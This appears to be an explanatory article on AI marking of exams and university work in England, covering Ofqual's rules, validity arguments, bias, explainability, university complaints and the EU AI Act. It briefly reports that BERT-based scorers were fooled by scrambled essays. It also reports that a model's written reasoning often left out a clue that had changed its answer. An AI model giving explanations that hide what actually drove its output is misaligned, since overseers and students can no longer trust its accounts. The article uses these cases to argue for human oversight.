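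Colleges that mark their own students' work for a qualification must follow the rule too. City & Guilds, a large provider of vocational qualifications, tells them in its guide *Using AI with confidence* that assessors remain fully accountable for marks and feedback even when they use AI tools.

Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026. In its notice of the change, reprinted by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual says that its regulatory approach "remains the same". The emphasis has changed somewhat, as the paper's introduction now mentions efficiency, productivity and growth as well as risk. The exam technology industry wants to go faster. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a trade body, argues that human oversight should be part of using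 AI responsibly and not a reason to avoid innovation.

### Why agreement is not enough

The rules forbid using AI as the sole or main marker. According to Williamson, justifying such use would require a validity argument for the particular qualification, covering its students, subject matter and types of question. Good results in an English language test would not justify AI marking in A-level history.

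The argument needs more evidence as the stakes rise and as AI has more influence on the result. If a model only flags examiners whose marking looks odd, a board mainly needs to know that the flags are useful and that the second examiners can judge them. If the model's mark is the only one, its errors directly affect the student's result. A model that marks one four-mark question on an 80-mark paper can also do much less damage than one that marks the whole paper.

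Exam boards also have to say what they claim about the model's marks. Williamson lists four possible claims: that the marks predict what an examiner would have given, complement an examiner's marks, replicate what examiners do, or improve on it. Agreement with examiners, on its own, supports only the first claim, because a model could predict their marks from features that have little to do with the subject.

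High agreement can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 1,000 students answer the bond question from earlier. The model matches the examiners on 95% of the 960 answers that use the textbook's language. In the other 40, students explain the point in their own words, and the model matches the examiners on only 40%. Overall agreement is about 93%, but most of the students who used their own words, and who may have thought hardest about the question, get the wrong mark.

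The e-Assessment Association cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers. The software sent answers to a person when its confidence was low. The agreement rate is encouraging, but the association doesn't say what kind of questions these were or whether the errors affected some students more than others.

Williamson adds that the quality of the human marks limits the strength of the argument. If the examiners' marks are poor evidence of what students know, marks from a model that matches them perfectly will be no better.

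### One answer, from the page to a university place

Williamson describes several ways to organise a validity argument. The table below follows one that Shaw and Crisp developed for traditional exams, with extra steps for the problems that AI introduces. It applies the argument to the bond question, which asks whether a bond's price rises or falls when interest rates rise, and why. In this example, the question appears on an A-level economics paper worth 80 marks.

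| Step in the argument | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The question tests understanding of bond prices | Economics teachers check it against the syllabus, and students explain their answers aloud | Students can earn all four marks by reciting a memorised paragraph |
| The model uses the whole answer | Staff compare the typed text with the scan, and remove parts of answers to see whether the mark changes | The model ignores a sentence on a continuation sheet |
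| The mark reflects the economics in the answer | Two examiners mark blind, and testers reword or scramble some answers | A jumble of the right terms earns four marks, or a correct point in plain English earns none |
| The mark means the same for every group of students | The board compares model and human marks for groups with equal attainment | Students writing in a second language lose marks that examiners would give them |
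| The total shows how students would do on other suitable questions | The paper covers the syllabus, and the model marks many different questions accurately | The model does badly on a new question or after an update |
| The grade indicates wider competence in economics | Marks are consistent with students' results on other economics papers | Marks follow students' vocabulary more closely than those results |
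| A university can use the grade to choose students | The board checks decisions near the grade boundaries, and universities track how students do later | Marking errors change many grades, or the grade says little about later success |

The argument fails if any step fails, even if the evidence for the other steps is excellent. For example, newer models in the mock GCSE study agreed with examiners at least as well as the examiners agreed with each other, but this is good evidence for only part of the third step.

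One student wrote, "It falls. You still only get £30, and nobody wants that when other bonds pay better." Examiners first have to decide whether this implies that buyers will pay less, which would earn the fourth mark. Until they do, there is no agreed mark to compare with the model's. If they award it, testers can check how the model marks altered versions of the answer. Replacing "nobody wants that" with "demand decreases" should leave the mark unchanged, while shuffling the words into nonsense or deleting the second sentence should reduce it. If the mark doesn't fall after the deletion, the model is probably not using the whole answer, and Ofqual's rules require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence.

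Scrambled answers are a realistic test of a marking model. Williamson cites research in which scoring systems built on BERT, an early Google language model, gave shuffled, off-topic and nonsensical essays higher scores than they deserved, and were easier to fool than older scoring software. Students may also write differently once they know a machine is marking. A trial on answers written for a human examiner can therefore overstate how well the model would mark in use.

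Hiding students' names doesn't guarantee fair marking. Williamson reports a 2024 finding by Johnson and Zhang that GPT-4o was better at predicting the ethnicity of an essay's writer than the essay's score. They could not tell exactly which aspects of the writing explained this. GPT-4o is now an old model, but an exam board would still have to run this test on whatever model it planned to use.

Showing that a system that marks one question well also marks others well is especially laborious in England, where boards write new questions for each exam. Williamson cites a recommendation by Schneider and colleagues to check a marking system on every exam, even if it has done well on earlier ones. If two examiners each marked 500 answers to every question on a 30-question paper, they would assign 30,000 marks. That is 1% of the work of marking every answer once if the exam has 100,000 candidates,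 and half if it has 2,000. AI marking may therefore save a lot of work in GCSE maths but very little in a minority language.

The board also has to check how marking errors affect grades. If the economics paper has ten four-mark questions and the model is too generous by 0.2 marks on each, everyone gains two marks, and the board can correct this by raising the grade boundary by two marks. But if only students who use textbook language gain the two marks, raising the boundary corrects their grades and makes some of the other students miss a grade they should have received. If 3% of those other students are on each mark near the boundary, about 6% of them will miss the grade.

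### Who can explain a mark

Students who challenge a mark may want to know why they got it. *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) argues that an examiner's explanation deserves more trust than a model's. Morley and Walland are researchers at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs exams itself. They imagine an examiner overseeing automated marking who finds that some marks are wrong. The examiner can see that something has failed because the board has planted scripts with known marks, but finding out why is much harder.

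Some tools estimate how much each word contributed to a mark. For the bond answer, they might show that "falls" and "£30" raised the mark, but they would not show whether the model had connected the fixed payment with the lower price, which is what the question tests. The examiner could ask the model for its reasons, but these may not match how it produced the mark. Morley and Walland describe an experiment by Anthropic in which researchers added a clue to questions. In one set of questions, when the clue changed the model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the clue only about 30% of the time.

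People also give reasons that are not the real ones, and some philosophers think AI is held to an unfairly high standard. Williamson reports Maclure's reply, which compares the model with an institution instead of a single mind. A judge may be biased, but courts have procedures that limit the damage. Examiners similarly work within a system of training, shared marking exercises and supervision, and an examiner whose marks look wrong has to justify them to a team leader.

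This is a good reply to the claim that human marking is just as opaque, but it doesn't rule out AI marking. A board can subject a model to the same planted scripts, monitoring and appeals. The useful comparison is then between the whole marking process with and without the model. The model still couldn't reliably explain a disputed mark, so someone else would have to work out what mark the answer deserved.

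### Faster results and fewer examiners

Williamson sees advantages in AI marking. It could reduce costs, produce results sooner and make qualifications available to more schools and students. Some systems might remove random differences between examiners, and some could reduce bias. If AI assessed the coursework and performances that teachers now mark, teachers would have more time for other work.

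A board would need to show these benefits in its own exams and count the costs of the whole process. Prompting a general-purpose model is cheap, but it is expensive to collect evidence that its marks are valid. The case for using a model is strongest where an exam repeatedly tests the same skill in similar students, because the board can spread that expense over many rounds. New Zealand's writing test comes close to this. Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, acknowledges in *Ofqual boss* the appeal of saving teachers time but sets out the difficulties AI would have to overcome in national exams.

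In England, as in New Zealand, many examiners are teachers who use what they learn from marking in their classes. If boards replaced most of them with software, schools might lose some of this expertise over time, and boards might have fewer people to call on if the software failed during the exam season. Boards could pay teachers to mark purely as training, but Williamson warns that this might have lower priority than live marking does today and lose its funding once the initial enthusiasm had passed.

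The loss would also undermine the validity argument. Two examiners must mark the bond question blind before anyone can tell how well a model marks it, and examiners must decide whether an implied point earns the fourth mark. A board that stopped training people to make these decisions might save money for several years but gradually lose its ability to check the model.

What counts as a good answer also changes over time. A model trained on marks from 2026 would still apply that year's standards in 2032, even if economists had started to teach bonds differently. Examiners adjust to such changes partly by discussing new answers with each other. Retraining the model could solve the problem, but would require new human marks.

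### Academic judgement in university complaints

University students in England can take an unresolved complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from reviewing any part of a complaint that depends on academic judgement. A student therefore cannot use the OIA to argue that an essay deserved 68 instead of 62. Courts have also long refused to decide what mark or class of degree a student should have received.

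The protection has limits. Jim Dickinson's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, published in October 2026 on the higher education news site Wonkhe, explains how the OIA interprets it. Academic judgement covers matters on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can examine the facts of a case and the fairness of the procedure, so a student can complain if the university added up the marks wrongly or ignored its own rules on second marking.

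These rules were settled before universities had chatbots. Dickinson argues that a student still can't dispute an expert's view of an essay, but can dispute whether an expert formed one, because that is a question of fact. If a model proposed the mark of 62 and a lecturer clicked "approve", the student could ask the OIA to look into whether the lecturer or the model had decided it.

In an OIA case summary from July 2025, a student on a Master of Business Administration course claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to the result of an AI detection tool.

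The case is of little help in deciding complaints about marks that AI did propose. The complaint was about feedback, and a marker can form an expert view of a dissertation and then use software to put it into words. The OIA could also rely on the marker's account. Dickinson points out that this account will change once AI is officially part of marking, and reasonably presumes that the university's defence will change with it, though this isn't yet the law.

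Wonkhe also reports that the OIA's draft new rules describe academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. Keeping that wording in the final version would seem to strengthen Dickinson's case, since "someone" means a person, not software. But a university could reply that the lecturer who approved the mark had the expertise and agreed with it, and the dispute would then be about what the lecturer did.

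Dickinson goes further and argues that AI saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking, and that the mark is then no longer the academic's judgement. This is persuasive for a lecturer who starts from the model's mark, but less so for one who reads the essay, chooses a mark and then uses AI to draft comments, because AI could save time on the writing without affecting the judgement. Dickinson also cites the Greek experiment as showing that teachers' deference to AI hurts students, but the experiment's result for generous marks was too imprecise to rule out a similar effect in students' favour.

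Expert judgement can decide the marks without an expert reading every answer. In a multiple-choice test, experts use that judgement when they write the questions and the key. A complaint that the key is wrong is about academic judgement, while a complaint that the scanner misread a box is about a fact. But if nobody reads an essay, the lecturer's approval of the rubric covers only part of the marking decision. An adjudicator might reason this way, though the July 2025 case didn't require it.

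If a university lost the protection, the student would not necessarily get a higher mark, because the OIA still couldn't decide for itself that the essay was worth 68. The more natural remedy would be to have an expert mark it properly. That would be cheap for one student but very expensive for a whole year group whose marks came from the same process.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows AI marking but classes systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Schools and universities that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and says overseers must be able to disregard or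 override the system.

Like Ofqual, the Act is less strict about quality assurance. It exempts some systems that only check work people have already done. Its introductory text gives the example of software that flags when a teacher's grading departs from their usual pattern. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles individuals.

Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Institutions should therefore check the current text before relying on the original date. This could include some English institutions, since the Act can cover organisations outside the EU if the output of their systems is used there.

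### What a signature proves

A signature on a mark proposed by AI identifies who is responsible for it, which helps a student who wants to complain and may encourage the signer to take care. But it doesn't show that anyone judged the work, which Ofqual's rules require and the protection for universities depends on. It also does little to prevent the biased or inaccurate marks that Ofqual is worried about if the signer rarely changes anything.

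Ofqual's definition of an assessor leaves some doubt about the minimum human involvement required. It includes people who review marking, so an exam board might argue that an examiner who approves AI marks is an assessor. But under the definition, marking or reviewing involves using criteria to judge what the student has achieved, so someone who approves a mark without comparing the answer with the criteria has not reviewed it. Williamson leaves open whether experts who monitor only the statistics of automated marking would provide enough human oversight.

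When software has already supplied a mark, a lecturer can sign it off without looking at the essay. Marking without AI can be careless too, as when a tired lecturer skims an essay and writes down 62, but the lecturer still has to come up with the mark, which is difficult without looking at the essay.

The time a lecturer spends approving marks can sometimes reveal whether they exercised academic judgement. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026), a quality assurance manager at a business school illustrates lecturers' workload with a class of 50 students who each write a 1,500-word essay. Reading those 75,000 words once takes five hours at 250 words a minute. If the software's log shows that a lecturer approved all 50 marks in half an hour, the lecturer's signatures will be poor evidence of academic judgement.

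A mark and a few notes that the lecturer saved before seeing the model's output would be better evidence. If the lecturer later changed the mark, the record could include the reason and the passage in the essay that prompted the change. A student who appealed could then get an explanation from someone who had read the work. This would take up much of the time that AI was supposed to save on marking, although AI could still draft comments or flag marks for a second look.
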